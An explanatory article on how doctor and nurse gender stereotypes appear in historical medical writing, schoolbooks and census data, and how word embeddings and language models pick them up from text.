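# Historical gender and job stereotypes in text, and how language models absorb them

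## The doctor and nurse example, and the terms needed to follow it

Language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting words in very large collections of text. Some of that text is old, and older English writing tends to associate jobs with a gender. A medical textbook from around 1950 would usually use "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse. A model that learns from enough pages like that will do the same. Given the words "The doctor picked up", it will tend to continue with "his bag".

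A job stereotype is a general expectation that a job belongs to one gender, regardless of how many men and women actually do it. Doctor and nurse are a convenient example because people in the two jobs work together and are mentioned together, and because official counts of who held these jobs go back far enough to compare the writing with the workforce. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* gives the usual account of how the stereotype gets into a model: the training text describes doctors more often as men and nurses mostly as women, and the model picks up the pattern. AIhub, a news site about AI research, makes the same point in terms of pronouns, with "doctor" and "CEO" closer to male pronouns and "nurse" and "secretary" closer to female ones. Neither account depends on the age of the text, so the pattern could come from old books or from last year's web pages.

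### From a collection of text to a chatbot

A corpus is a collection of text that people study or use to train a model. It can be three hundred nursing manuals or a large part of the web.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict words in a corpus. The software hides the next word in a passage (in some designs, a word in the middle), and the model assigns a probability to every word available to it. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the hidden word slightly more probable, and repeats the process with another word. The model receives no information about doctors except the words people have written around "doctor".

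Franziska Sofia Hafner of the Oxford Internet Institute writes in *Do language models have an issue with gender?* that language models learn from billions of sentences, taken from sources ranging from feminist blogs, health websites and corporate diversity statements to tabloids and men's-rights threads on Reddit. From these, a model learns how a sentence with a given opening is likely to continue. Hafner stresses that when the likely continuation is sexist, the model has not malfunctioned, because it learned that continuation the same way it learned everything else.

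A base model is the model at the end of pre-training. It does little except continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, preferences or rewards. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on the German technology site heise online about the international report of that name, describes post-training as refining a model for specific tasks after the main training, and reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage.

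Most people only use a model after post-training. Hafner notes that developers use this stage partly to keep the worst stereotypes out of the model's answers. A chatbot's careful reply about the doctor and the nurse is therefore weak evidence about what its base model absorbed.

### Who held the jobs in 1950, and who holds them now

In April 1950, the US census counted 191,947 civilians working as physicians and surgeons, of whom 11,714, or 6.1 percent, were women. Of the 398,194 professional nurses, 388,511, or 97.6 percent, were women. *1950 Census Findings on Health Occupations*, an article in the February 1953 issue of the government journal *Public Health Reports*, gives these figures as preliminary. According to the article, the physician count probably included some medical students and many thousands of chiropractors, dentists, osteopaths and veterinarians, and the nurse count included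 graduate nurses whether or not they were registered. It is therefore safer to say that about 6 percent of physicians were women than to give the figure as 6.1 percent.

Even so, text closely matched the workforce. An author who wrote "he" for every doctor and "she" for every nurse in 1950 would have used the wrong pronoun for about 21,400 out of 590,000 people.

The best single current figure for doctors comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges, whose *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026) reports that women are 39.2 percent of 1,044,078 active physicians. For registered nurses, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 87.3 percent were women in 2025. The Bureau's yearly job tables give no single share for all physicians. In its *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, women were 25.9 percent of surgeons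 and 41.7 percent of the large remainder category, "other physicians", in 2025, while the groups for radiologists and emergency physicians were too small for a percentage. The Bureau's 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

Separate counts support both figures. The state medical boards' tally, *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025), reports that women made up 39 percent of license holders. The federal *2022 National Sample Survey of Registered Nurses Snapshot* (2024) reports that men made up 12 percent of registered nurses. The Institute for Women's Policy Research, a nonprofit in Washington, has census figures for doctors for the years in between on its website.

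| Year | Women among physicians | Women among registered or professional nurses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 4.6% | – | *1950 Census Findings on Health Occupations* |
| 1950 | 6.1% | 97.6% | *1950 Census Findings on Health Occupations* |
| 1970 | 9.7% | – | Institute for Women's Policy Research |
| 2000 | 26.8% | – | Institute for Women's Policy Research |
| 2010 | 32.4% | – | Institute for Women's Policy Research |
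| 2025 | 39.2% | 87.3% | AAMC for physicians, Bureau of Labor Statistics for nurses |

The rows come from counts that define "physician" differently, so a gap of one or two percentage points means little, but the overall change is far larger. Using "he" for every doctor and "she" for every nurse would now be wrong for roughly 409,000 female doctors and 450,000 male nurses.

The stereotype that doctors are men has lost much more accuracy than the stereotype that nurses are women. "She" is still right for about seven in eight nurses, but "he" is wrong for about four in ten doctors, and that share varies widely by specialty. By the AAMC figures, women are 67.2 percent of pediatricians and 7.0 percent of orthopedic surgeons. Writing "he" for an unknown orthopedic surgeon today is about as accurate as writing "he" for an unknown doctor was in 1950.

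The current workforce figures also show why a model that links doctors with men may not have learned the link from old books. If a corpus contained only text from 2025 and mentioned men and women in each job in proportion to the workforce, "doctor" would still appear with "he" more often than with "she", and "nurse" would appear with "she" far more often than with "he".

### One sentence, three meanings

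Take an invented sentence of the kind a hospital handbook might have contained in 1950:

"The doctor finishes his rounds at noon, and the nurse writes up her notes."

The author may have been accurately describing an ordinary day in a hospital where, as in most hospitals at the time, the doctors were men and the nurses were women.

Or the author may have been following a rule of grammar. Generic "he" is the older English habit of using "he" for a person of unstated gender, as in "the physician should wash his hands". English speakers have used "they" for one unspecified person since the fourteenth century, but grammarians condemned this from the mid-eighteenth century, and writers who accepted the rule used "he" instead. Such a writer need not have had any view about women in medicine. Generic "he" became a political issue only in the 1970s.

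Generic "he" could explain the doctor's "his", but a writer who applied the rule evenly would have written "his notes" for the nurse too. The switch to "her" means that the writer pictured the nurse as a woman, which makes it harder to believe that the doctor's "his" was wholly neutral.

The remaining possibility is a norm, a view about who ought to do the job. English uses the present tense for rules as well as descriptions, so a sentence in which the doctor, a man, goes round and decides, and the nurse, a woman, writes it down can be read as either. The norm did exist. The National Library of Medicine's *Picturing the Gender of Nursing*, an exhibition of historical pictures, describes how children learned from games, toys and stories that nursing was women's work, with girls brought up to be nurses and boys to be soldiers and doctors. Its twentieth-century images repeatedly show the nurse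 as the male doctor's handmaiden. Baum (2026), in *Gloria Steinem and the changing face of medicine*, remembers the same expectation from medical school in the 1960s, where men were supposed to become doctors and women nurses, teachers, wives or mothers. This is one urologist's memory after sixty years, so it is better evidence of what the norm was like than of how many people held it.

The norm against women practicing medicine helped keep the statistic at 6 percent, though a count can't show whether women should practice medicine. According to Baum, medical schools began to confront their discriminatory admission practices around the time of Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. The large rise in the table comes after that.

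The 1950 figures for men in nursing also depend on which job titles are counted. The census article grouped four occupations under nursing: professional nurses, student nurses, practical nurses and hospital attendants. Men were 12 percent of the four together but only 2.4 percent of the professional nurses, because most of the men, 83,117 out of about 100,000, worked as attendants. Women therefore made up a larger share of the people called nurses than of the people doing the work. The National Library of Medicine points out that men had nursed for centuries in religious orders and armies, and later in psychiatric hospitals. Around 1908 the Battle Creek Sanitarium in Michigan employed male and female nurses in equal numbers.

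During pre-training, a model receives "The doctor finishes" and has to predict the next word, which in this sentence is "his". The author may have chosen "his" to describe the doctors on a real ward, to follow a grammar book, or out of a belief that women had no business being doctors. Training adjusts the model's numbers in the same way in all three cases, because the text doesn't include the author's reason for choosing the word.

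This holds for a single sentence, but a model also trains on the surrounding pages. An author with strong views may say a chapter later that women lack the nerve for surgery, and the model learns from that too. Authors also reveal their assumptions through marked terms, which are phrases that name gender because it is unexpected, such as "lady doctor" or "male nurse". An author who writes "lady doctor" shows that a plain "doctor" would have meant a man. Such evidence can sometimes show which of the three meanings applies, but an ordinary pronoun in a single sentence does not, and neither does an ordinary "he" in a model's output.

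The difference matters to anyone correcting a corpus. An editor who changed every generic "his" to "their" would remove the grammatical habit but leave the remark about women and surgery unchanged.

### Harm by portrayal and harm by treatment

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for thirty short stories set in a hospital, and the doctor in every story is a man. Researchers call this representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group is portrayed. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common definition, under which a system causes this harm when it portrays one group of people as worse than another, insults a group's dignity, or leaves a group out as if it did not exist. The hospital stories fit the last part because they leave out women doctors. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites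 an older example, an image search for "doctor" that returned more men than women.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank applications for surgical training, and the model ranks a woman below a man with the same record. This is allocational harm, which *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines as the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services. The paper's examples are loans and jobs.

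Harm by treatment is easier to identify than harm by portrayal because it involves a particular applicant, decision and date. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes harms of treatment as immediate and easy to quantify, and harms of portrayal as long-term processes that affect people's beliefs and attitudes and often lead to unequal treatment. Corvi and colleagues argue that portrayal does some of its harm immediately, because a stereotyping output entrenches a social hierarchy at the moment the model produces it. Its effects on readers' beliefs can come then or later. They also count neutral and flattering generalizations as stereotyping, so praise for nurses as naturally caring women would qualify.

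These definitions don't settle how many of the thirty stories should have a woman as the doctor. About eighteen male doctors would match the American workforce of 2025, and fifteen would match an even split, so thirty out of thirty is too many by either standard. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about which number a model should aim for, if either.

The case of the applicant for surgical training is simpler. She has her own record, and the share of women among surgeons has no bearing on how good it is. A model might rank real applicants fairly or unfairly whether the doctors in its stories are mostly men or evenly split between men and women, so its rankings and its stories have to be tested separately.

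## How older medical books, journals and schoolbooks assign jobs to men and women

Medical writers seldom had to state that doctors were men. Readers inferred it from the pronouns, from job titles with "lady" or "male" in front of them, from descriptions of one person giving orders to another, from the photographs, and from who was left out. Researchers can count some of these cues much more easily than others, which has shaped what they know about old text.

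### Pronouns for doctors and nurses

The American Medical Association revised its code of ethics repeatedly between 1847 and 1957, but the 1957 version still called the physician "he". *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) quotes the first code, of 1847, which refers to "his attendance" on the incurably ill. It traces the right to choose patients back to the 1912 code, which made the physician "free to choose whom he will serve". The 1957 revision cut the code to ten short principles, the fifth of which begins "A physician may choose whom he will serve." The World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (1949) also uses a masculine pronoun, requiring a doctor to practice "his profession" without regard to profit.

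These rules applied to women doctors too, so the "he" in them has to be generic. The 1957 principle also uses "him" for the patient, saying that a physician who has taken on a patient "may not neglect him", and doctors in 1957 knew that some patients were women. In the principle's four sentences, the physician gets eight masculine pronouns and the patient gets one. Software that counts pronouns near the word "physician" would therefore record a strong link with men, even though the writers were probably just following a rule of grammar.

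Writers on nursing broke that rule without comment. Parsons (1916), in an ethics textbook for student nurses at Massachusetts General Hospital, wrote that once a superintendent of nurses had chosen her trainees, "she must begin at once" to direct their attention to ethics. Parsons used "she" even for the person in charge, so the pronoun depended on the occupation, whatever the person's rank.

A gynecologist's patient is always a woman, so a writer can't use the generic "he" for both doctor and patient. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Orifice* (Scully and Bart, 1973) quotes a 1968 book, *The World of a Gynecologist*, in which the gynecologist, "if he is kind", may give his patient "a glimpse of God's image". At the time, 93.4 percent of gynecologists were men. The book's author may have been using the generic "he", describing his colleagues, or both.

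A text that calls a surgeon "he" is not necessarily old. In 2017, *Annals of Surgery* published a presidential address to the European Surgical Association whose title asked whether the modern surgeon was "Still a Master of his Trade". According to Retraction Watch (2017), the journal apologized for overlooking the male pronouns and retracted the paper until they were revised.

### Why "male nurse" can outnumber "female nurse"

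In 1973 a Stanford committee that selected hospital interns reviewed the letters recommending women. Evens (2024), in *PlayDoc M.D*, quotes one that praises a candidate, Patty, for having none of the hang-ups "sometimes associated with female physician". "Female physician" is a marked term, and critics of the stereotype use such terms too. The scholarly chapter *How to Be a Woman Doctor* adapts Simone de Beauvoir's line about becoming a woman to argue that one becomes "a woman doctor".

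People tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone already assumes. Language researchers call this reporting bias, and it makes counts of marked terms misleading.

Suppose a collection of text from 1950 mentions 10,000 nurses, about 240 of them men and 9,760 women, in proportion to the workforce of the time. Suppose also that writers put "male" before "nurse" for half of the men and "female" before it for one in 200 of the women. The collection then contains "male nurse" 120 times and "female nurse" about 49 times. Someone who counted only these two phrases would conclude that 71 percent of nurses were men, when the true figure was 2.4 percent.

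The marking rates in that example are invented, but the condition for the reversal is easy to work out. "Male nurse" is the commoner phrase whenever

(rate of marking men ÷ rate of marking women) > (share of women ÷ share of men).

With the 1950 figures, the right-hand side is 97.6 ÷ 2.4, or about 41. For "male nurse" to overtake "female nurse", writers would have to be about 41 times as likely to mention a nurse's gender when the nurse was a man. A writer who almost never had a reason to type "female nurse" could easily reach that ratio. By 2025 the threshold had dropped to about 7. For doctors, "female doctor" overtakes "male doctor" at a ratio of about 15 in 1950 and 1.6 in 2025. Writers presumably also have less reason to point out that a doctor is a woman now that four in ten doctors are women, so the phrase counts could move in either direction as the workforce changes.

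Pronouns are safer to count than marked terms such as "female nurse" because English grammar pushes writers to choose a pronoun whether or not the person's gender is surprising. An author who would never write "female nurse" still has to write "her notes". Marked terms are still useful because they can indicate which gender the writers didn't expect. Frequent use of "male nurse" in a text is a sign that its writers expected nurses to be women.

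### Orders, pictures and people left out

In 1893 Lystra Gretter and a committee at a Detroit nursing school wrote the *Florence Nightingale Pledge* for new nurses, modeling it on the Hippocratic oath. In it, the nurse promises to "aid the physician in his work". The nurse speaks as "I", so the only gendered pronoun in that promise is the physician's. A pronoun count would pick up the male doctor and find nothing about the nurse. It would also miss the more important point that the work belongs to the doctor and the nurse helps with it.

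Hospital etiquette also placed nurses below doctors. An online exhibit from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee Libraries describes how nurses had to stand when a doctor came in, give up their chairs, hold the door and carry "his medical charts". Student nurses also took orders from head nurses and supervisors, so women did give orders, but to other women. The exhibit is a present-day account of old customs, yet it still refers to the doctor as "his", so even an accurate modern history can add to the association between doctors and men in a corpus.

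The best-known case involving pictures is *The Anatomical Basis of Medical Practice*, published in 1971 by three Duke University professors, Frederick Becker, James Wilson and John Gehweiler. It illustrated surface anatomy with pin-up photographs of naked women by Peter Gowland, who also photographed *Playboy* centerfolds. Becker Medical Library's *Five centuries of gender bias in anatomy* contrasts the women's provocative poses with those of the male models, who stand plainly so that students can see the anatomy. In the preface, the professors wrote that an "attractive, well-turned specimen" would rarely consult the doctor and that "he should be prepared for this pleasant shock". They added that they couldn't supply the models' addresses because their wives had burned their address books.

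*The Lancet* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* reviewed the book favorably. Estelle Ramey, a physiologist at Georgetown who headed the Association of Women in Science, led the protest against it. Evens recounts that Ramey told a congressional hearing on the 1974 Women's Educational Equity Act that the book came from the "adolescent fantasies of the authors". She was more troubled by the myths about women's hormones, sexuality and mental health that ran through the rest of the medical literature. Other teachers used similar pictures. In 1973 Mary Howell, the first female dean at Harvard Medical School, surveyed more than 140 women at 41 medical schools, and they mentioned pin-up photographs in lectures more than a dozen times.

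A text-only corpus would lose Gowland's photographs but keep the preface, which calls the doctor "he" and the woman a "specimen". It would miss bias that other books show only in pictures. Florence Denmark's 1982 review of psychology textbooks, summarized in Psychiatric Times' *Gender Bias in Psychiatric Textbooks*, found that photographs more often showed men as therapists or researchers, while women were shown as mentally ill or watching a man run an experiment. The pin-up style also continued after the 1970s. McLachlan (2019), in *A textbook example of sexism in medical education*, objected to sexualized images of women in a surgical textbook with editions from 2002 and 2014.

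Omission is the hardest of these habits to catch, because no single sentence contains it. *Boys in White*, Howard Becker's 1961 study of the University of Kansas medical school, describes teachers who look over an applicant and wonder, "Will this bright boy really make a medical man?" The question is fine if the applicant is a boy. Readers can see the omission only if they know from other sources that women had been graduating from the same school since 1906.

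Some men stated the norm directly in print. In December 1971 the psychiatrist Harold Kaplan published a letter in *Playboy* about his survey of medical schools, quoting a dean who thought women "belong at home cooking or cleaning". Such statements are easy to recognize, but most people don't have them in mind when they talk about a textbook's "he" and "she".

### Most textbook studies are about patients

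Scully and Bart did the best-known content analysis of medical textbooks. They used the National Library of Medicine's catalog to list the general gynecology textbooks published in the United States since 1943, tried to obtain all 32, and read 27. They looked up each book's index entries on female sexuality and orgasm, and also read the books more generally. They grouped the books into three periods, divided by the publication of Alfred Kinsey's research on female sexuality in 1953 and the first reports from the sex researchers William Masters and Virginia Johnson in the early 1960s.

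| Claim in texts that indexed female sexuality | 1943–52 (4 texts) | 1953–62 (8 texts) | 1963–72 (9 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex is mainly for reproduction | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The male sex drive is stronger | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Women are "frigid" | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are too small to show that the books got worse. Scully and Bart also read only the latest edition of each title, so a book that stayed in print for thirty years counts once, in the decade of its last edition. There is better evidence that the textbooks changed little in response to new research. Authors after 1953 repeated the parts of Kinsey that fitted older views and ignored the rest, so the ideas in a book could be older than its publication date. Nine of the twelve most recent books favored the traditional female role, and one from 1971 put "feminine narcissism, masochism and passivity" at the core of the female personality.

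All of this concerns women as patients and wives. Scully and Bart didn't count how the books referred to doctors or nurses, and neither did most later studies. Studies in 1986 and 1994 found that anatomy and physical diagnosis textbooks had more illustrations of male bodies than of female ones, and researchers worried that students would come to see the male body as the norm.

In 1999 Raphael Leo and Maria Cartagena examined the case descriptions in six introductory psychiatry textbooks. According to Psychiatric Times, men outnumbered women in five of the six, and in four books the shortage of women was statistically significant. For disorders that are more common in one sex, the invented patient usually had that sex. For disorders that are equally common in both sexes or of unknown frequency, writers tended to choose a man. This is relevant to jobs because a writer who has no medical reason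 to prefer either sex for a patient faces much the same choice as one who needs a pronoun for "the physician".

In *Representation of Women and Women's Health in Australian Medical School Course Outlines*, Merone, Tsey and colleagues (2024) examined how six textbooks recommended by Australian medical schools covered six common conditions. They found no gender-stereotyped images, but only three images showed people: a photograph of a patient whose sex they couldn't determine, a drawing of a male body and a gender-neutral drawing. Ten chapters had no images, and 22 had only graphics such as graphs, scans and flow charts. Three images are too few to show that recent textbooks have improved on older ones. The text mostly treated men and women as identical, and only one of the 36 sections mentioned symptoms specific to women.

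### The nearest thing to a count of doctors

No published study appears to have counted how medical or nursing textbooks of the 1950s refer to doctors and nurses across their full text. The closest, Roeckner and Peebles's *A Look Through Time*, searched the prefaces and forewords of 24 editions of *Williams Obstetrics* and 11 editions of *Te Linde's Operative Gynecology* for a fixed list of words and topics, including pronouns. From 1941 through 1950, the prefaces referred to physicians as male 19 times and as female once.

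One in 20 is 5 percent, close to the roughly 6 percent of American physicians who were women in 1950. Twenty references are far too few to tell whether the writers were matching the workforce or using "he" by rule with one exception. The study also leaves out the chapters that students studied, covers only two titles in one specialty, and has no figures for nurses.

Male and female pronouns reached equal numbers in the 1990s, which Roeckner and Peebles interpret as a reflection of women's growing role in medicine. But women were only 26.8 percent of American physicians in 2000. Their share may have been larger in obstetrics, but a change in writing style could also have produced equal counts. An author who switches from "he" to "he or she" uses one pronoun of each gender every time, whatever the makeup of the workforce, so the pronouns could have reached parity before the profession did.

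The familiar claim that a 1950s textbook calls the doctor "he" and the nurse "she" therefore rests on examples and one very small count. It is probably true, since the ethics codes, the nursing manual, the prefaces and the employment figures all fit it. But nobody knows how often the textbooks depart from the pattern, or whether they used "she" for the nurse more consistently than "he" for the doctor. A proper count would have to cover whole chapters and work out whether each "he" was the doctor or the patient, which can be difficult, as the American Medical Association's principle shows.

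Better figures for physicians and nurses come from medical comics, a much newer and more unusual teaching material. Parsa, Hirsch and Schüttpelz-Brauns (2025), in *Representation of gender and people of color among healthcare professionals*, coded 2,688 characters in 995 German-language medical comics covering 2002 to 2019, most of them from cartoon anthologies and the rest from a textbook series. Men were 88 percent of the physicians, and women were 75 percent of the nursing staff. One person coded the characters using written criteria, and a second person's coding of 122 of them agreed substantially with the first.

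The comics' stereotype of nurses as women roughly matches real life, since about four in five nursing specialists in Germany in 2023 were women, but their stereotype of doctors as men does not. Women were 49 percent of working doctors in Germany in 2022, and although the share was lower when some of the comics came out, it was far above the comics' 12 percent by the end of the period. Men drew 99 percent of the comics, and a single artist drew 42 percent of the characters in the anthologies, so the sample reflects a small group of cartoonists more than German medicine as a whole.

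### Schoolbooks from 34 countries

Much more data is available for schoolbooks. *Sexist textbooks* (Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd, 2024) covers 1,255 English-language books from 34 countries, with 37.2 million words in total. Between September 2020 and February 2022, the researchers visited every education ministry's website and downloaded the learning materials, many of which governments had put online during the Covid-19 pandemic. They kept those in English and added books from other public sites. Governments published almost all of the books except those from Australia, Britain and the United States. Ministries were offering these books to pupils at the time, so any pattern in them is not confined to old text.

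Software first counted how often 68 male words, such as "he" and "man", and 68 matching female words appeared. The male words appeared 178,142 times and the female words 82,113 times, so about 32 percent of the total were female. Women and girls appeared less often than men and boys in 28 of the 34 countries. Words for women made up 36 percent of the words for adults, and words for girls made up 40 percent of the words for children. The main count excluded names because the software that identified them was often wrong. Including them raises the female share to about 36 percent.

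Crawfurd and colleagues counted sentences that contained both a job title and a male or female word. Of the 20 most common jobs in the books, 18 appeared more often with male words than with female words. The exceptions were "nurse" and "domestic help". Of all jobs with at least ten mentions, "physicist", "mathematician" and "salesperson" were among the most skewed towards male words.

Male words are twice as common as female words in these books, so a job with no link to either gender would still appear with male words about two times in three. The male majorities for 18 jobs therefore partly reflect the earlier finding that women are scarce. Nurse is stronger evidence of a link between a job and a gender because it had a female majority despite this imbalance.

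The method also makes mistakes about who holds the job. Crawfurd and colleagues give the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a male doctor although the man is the patient. "Salesman" counts as a male word next to "salesperson", which must help explain why that job scored as so male. The software also skipped every sentence that contained both male and female words, so it would not have counted a sentence that pairs a male doctor with a female nurse, such as "The doctor finishes his rounds at noon, and the nurse writes up her notes".

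The researchers therefore also used software that analyzes the grammar of each sentence, along with word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them. The grammar software linked verbs such as "rule", "guide" and "order" mostly with male characters, and "cook" and "bake" mostly with female ones. "Powerful" and "wise" were associated more with male characters, and "married" and "beautiful" with female ones. But women and men were each the subject of the sentence about 70 percent of the time, which suggests that the books showed both acting about equally often but doing different things.

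A fifth-grade social studies book from Pakistan uses generic "he" outside medicine, referring to the prime minister as "he" throughout without naming anyone. The prime minister was a man when the researchers wrote, but the book was describing the office, which a woman, Benazir Bhutto, had held as early as 1988. A seventh-grade home economics book from the same country tells pupils how "you can help your mother" with housework.

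The books differed widely by region. In those from South Asia, 14 of the 15 most common jobs appeared mostly with male words. In those from Australia, Britain and the United States, 6 of the 15 appeared mostly with female words or about equally with both. Afghanistan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and South Sudan had the lowest shares of female words after adjustment for subject, grade and length. Contrary to the stereotype, the jobs that appeared with female words across the whole collection were slightly more likely to be professional or managerial than those that appeared with male words, and less likely to be manual, although South Asia was an exception.

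Comparisons of jobs between individual countries are much less reliable. By the study's figures, the 37.2 million words contained only about 4,900 pairings of a job with a male word, and just nine countries had more than 250 pairings of a job with a male or female word. The study also used books that were available online, which may not be the ones children read. Country accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in how often female words appeared, and the book's subject for about the same amount, so two books from the same country could differ a great deal.

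Countries where women had stronger legal rights tended to have a larger share of female words in their textbooks. The share was about five percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the World Bank's index of women's economic and legal rights. Crawfurd and colleagues point out that unequal societies could influence their books, or the books could influence the children who read them. They also didn't compare the jobs in the books with each country's actual workforce, so a textbook in which most engineers are men might exaggerate the imbalance in one country and describe it accurately in another.

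## Measuring job stereotypes decade by decade in dated text

Measuring how a stereotype changed over a century takes more evidence than twenty pronouns from the prefaces of two textbooks. Researchers use digitized books, which have publication dates and contain billions of words. They usually summarize each decade with word embeddings, which Crawfurd and colleagues also used on schoolbooks.

### How software turns neighboring words into numbers

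Word2vec, the program behind most of this research, starts by giving every word in the vocabulary a random list of numbers, called a vector. It then works through the text one word at a time. When it reaches "doctor" in "the doctor finishes his rounds at noon", it adjusts the numbers so that "doctor" predicts nearby words such as "his" and "rounds" slightly better. It also picks a few words at random from the vocabulary, such as "turnip" and "treaty", and adjusts the numbers so that "doctor" predicts those slightly worse. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, which uses the same kind of historical embeddings, gives typical settings of 300 numbers per word, four neighbors on each side, and no vector for words that appear fewer than 500 times.

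After billions of these adjustments, words with similar neighbors have similar vectors. "Doctor" and "physician" get similar vectors even if they never share a sentence, because both tend to follow "consult" and come before "examined". "Doctor" and "he" can also get similar vectors without sharing a sentence, if both often appear near "his", "himself" or "wife". Counting the sentences that contain both "doctor" and "he" would miss this indirect link.

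### Scoring a job

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, turned these vectors into a score for each job. They averaged the vectors of 20 male words, such as "he", "father" and "uncle", and did the same for 20 female words. (One of the female words in their list is "femen", apparently a slip for "females".) They then compared the job's distance from each average:

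score = ‖job − men‖ − ‖job − women‖

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two vectors, found by subtracting one from the other number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A positive score means the job is closer to the female words, and a negative score means it is closer to the male words. At one point the paper's prose describes subtracting the distances in the opposite order, but its formula and graphs use the order shown here.

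Suppose each word had only two numbers instead of 300:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| he | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| man | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| she | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| woman | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| doctor | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| nurse | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The male average is (0.98, 0.14) and the female average is (0.14, 0.98). For "doctor":

- distance from men = √[(0.80 − 0.98)² + (0.60 − 0.14)²] = √0.244 = 0.494
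- distance from women = √[(0.80 − 0.14)² + (0.60 − 0.98)²] = √0.580 = 0.762
- score = 0.494 − 0.762 = −0.268

The same steps for "nurse" give 0.984 − 0.247 = 0.737. In this invented example, "nurse" leans female more strongly than "doctor" leans male. Real scores are much smaller, mostly between −0.15 and 0.15, because male and female words all refer to people and share many neighbors, so their averages lie close together.

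This way of measuring gender came from work on modern text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that an embedding trained on Google News articles contained a direction running from male to female, with jobs at different points along it. They wanted to remove the stereotypes before anyone built products on the embedding. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) then adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations. In an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, they found male names closer to career words and female names closer to family words, according to *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022). James Zou, who worked on both the Bolukbasi and Garg papers, told Stanford News that researchers could keep the stereotypes and use embeddings "as a microscope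 to study historical changes".

### Nine decades compared with the census

For the historical part of the study, Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings that other Stanford researchers had already trained, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The training text came from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). Each embedding was trained only on text from its own decade, so a change in a job's score between decades reflects a change in the text, apart from random error. For the present day, they used the Google News embedding, trained on about 100 billion words.

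They checked the scores against census figures for the percentage of women in each job minus the percentage of men. That difference would be about +95 for professional nurses and −88 for physicians in the 1950 figures.

For 66 jobs in the Google News embedding, the published paper and its regression table give an r squared of 0.499, which means that the share of women in a job accounts for about half of the variation in scores between jobs. Durrheim and colleagues incorrectly give this figure as r = .50, but the correlation r is about 0.71. The preprint, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), has 0.462, from a version of the analysis that used the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages.

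An r squared of about one half is close to the best result in the study. It was slightly higher for professional jobs alone, at 0.595, but much lower in embeddings trained on other modern text, at 0.149 for a large web crawl and 0.105 for Wikipedia combined with news-agency reports. Those two embeddings were also made with a different program, so the text may not be the only reason for the gap. In the historical embeddings, r squared ranged from 0.12 in the 1990s to 0.29 in the 1930s. For the 1950s it was 0.21, so a straight-line fit to women's share of each job left about four-fifths of the variation in job scores unexplained.

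The average score across all jobs leaned male in every decade, but moved steadily toward zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those jobs rose. Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade. They tested this by fitting one line to all nine decades, which gave an r squared of 0.236. Allowing each decade its own intercept raised that only to 0.298.

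The study's tables also contain evidence against that conclusion. With women's share of each job held constant, scores were about 0.023 higher in the 1990s than in the 1950s. On the study's fitted line, women's share of a job would have to rise by almost 50 percentage points to move its score that far. Something besides hiring therefore moved the scores toward women, possibly a decline in generic "he", more female characters in books, or a change in the kinds of books in the collection.

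Zero is not a neutral score in the historical embeddings either. In the 1950s, the fitted line puts a job split evenly between men and women at −0.049. It puts even a job held entirely by women at −0.024, which is still closer to the male words. The same is true in every other decade. A negative score alone therefore doesn't show that writers thought of a job as men's work. Comparing two jobs within the same decade is safer, because whatever pulls all the scores toward men affects both.

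### Nurses lead the list, but doctors are hard to find

"Nurse" was the most female-leaning job in each of the nine decades and in the Google News embedding, where it leaned further toward women than the census figures alone would predict.

"Doctor" did not fit the stereotype of a male job. The ten most male-leaning jobs included "architect" and "surveyor" in every decade, and "engineer" and "lawyer" in most, but never "doctor", "physician" or "surgeon". In the 1920s, when nearly all doctors were men, "doctor" was the eighth most female-leaning of about 70 jobs. In the 1990s, "physician" was ninth and "doctor" tenth.

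The likely reason is that doctors appear in text alongside nurses, midwives, mothers and female patients. Crawfurd and colleagues' sentence counts don't distinguish the doctor from the patient, and neither does a program that learns from neighboring words, so "she went to the doctor" pulls "doctor" toward women. A larger corpus doesn't correct this. "Sailor" was among the ten most female-leaning jobs in three decades, perhaps because writers call ships "she". In Google News, "secretary" leaned much less female than the workforce would predict, probably because reporters use the word for cabinet members.

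Garg and colleagues warn against relying on the rank of any single word, since embeddings are noisy. That warning applies less to "nurse", which ranked first all nine times. But the study's job rankings don't support the claim that old books linked doctors with men.

### The 1960s, and the words for women

For the study's best-known result, Garg and colleagues scored a long list of adjectives the same way they had scored jobs, and identified the ones most closely associated with women in each decade.

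| Decade | Five most female-leaning adjectives, strongest first |
|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid |
| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring |

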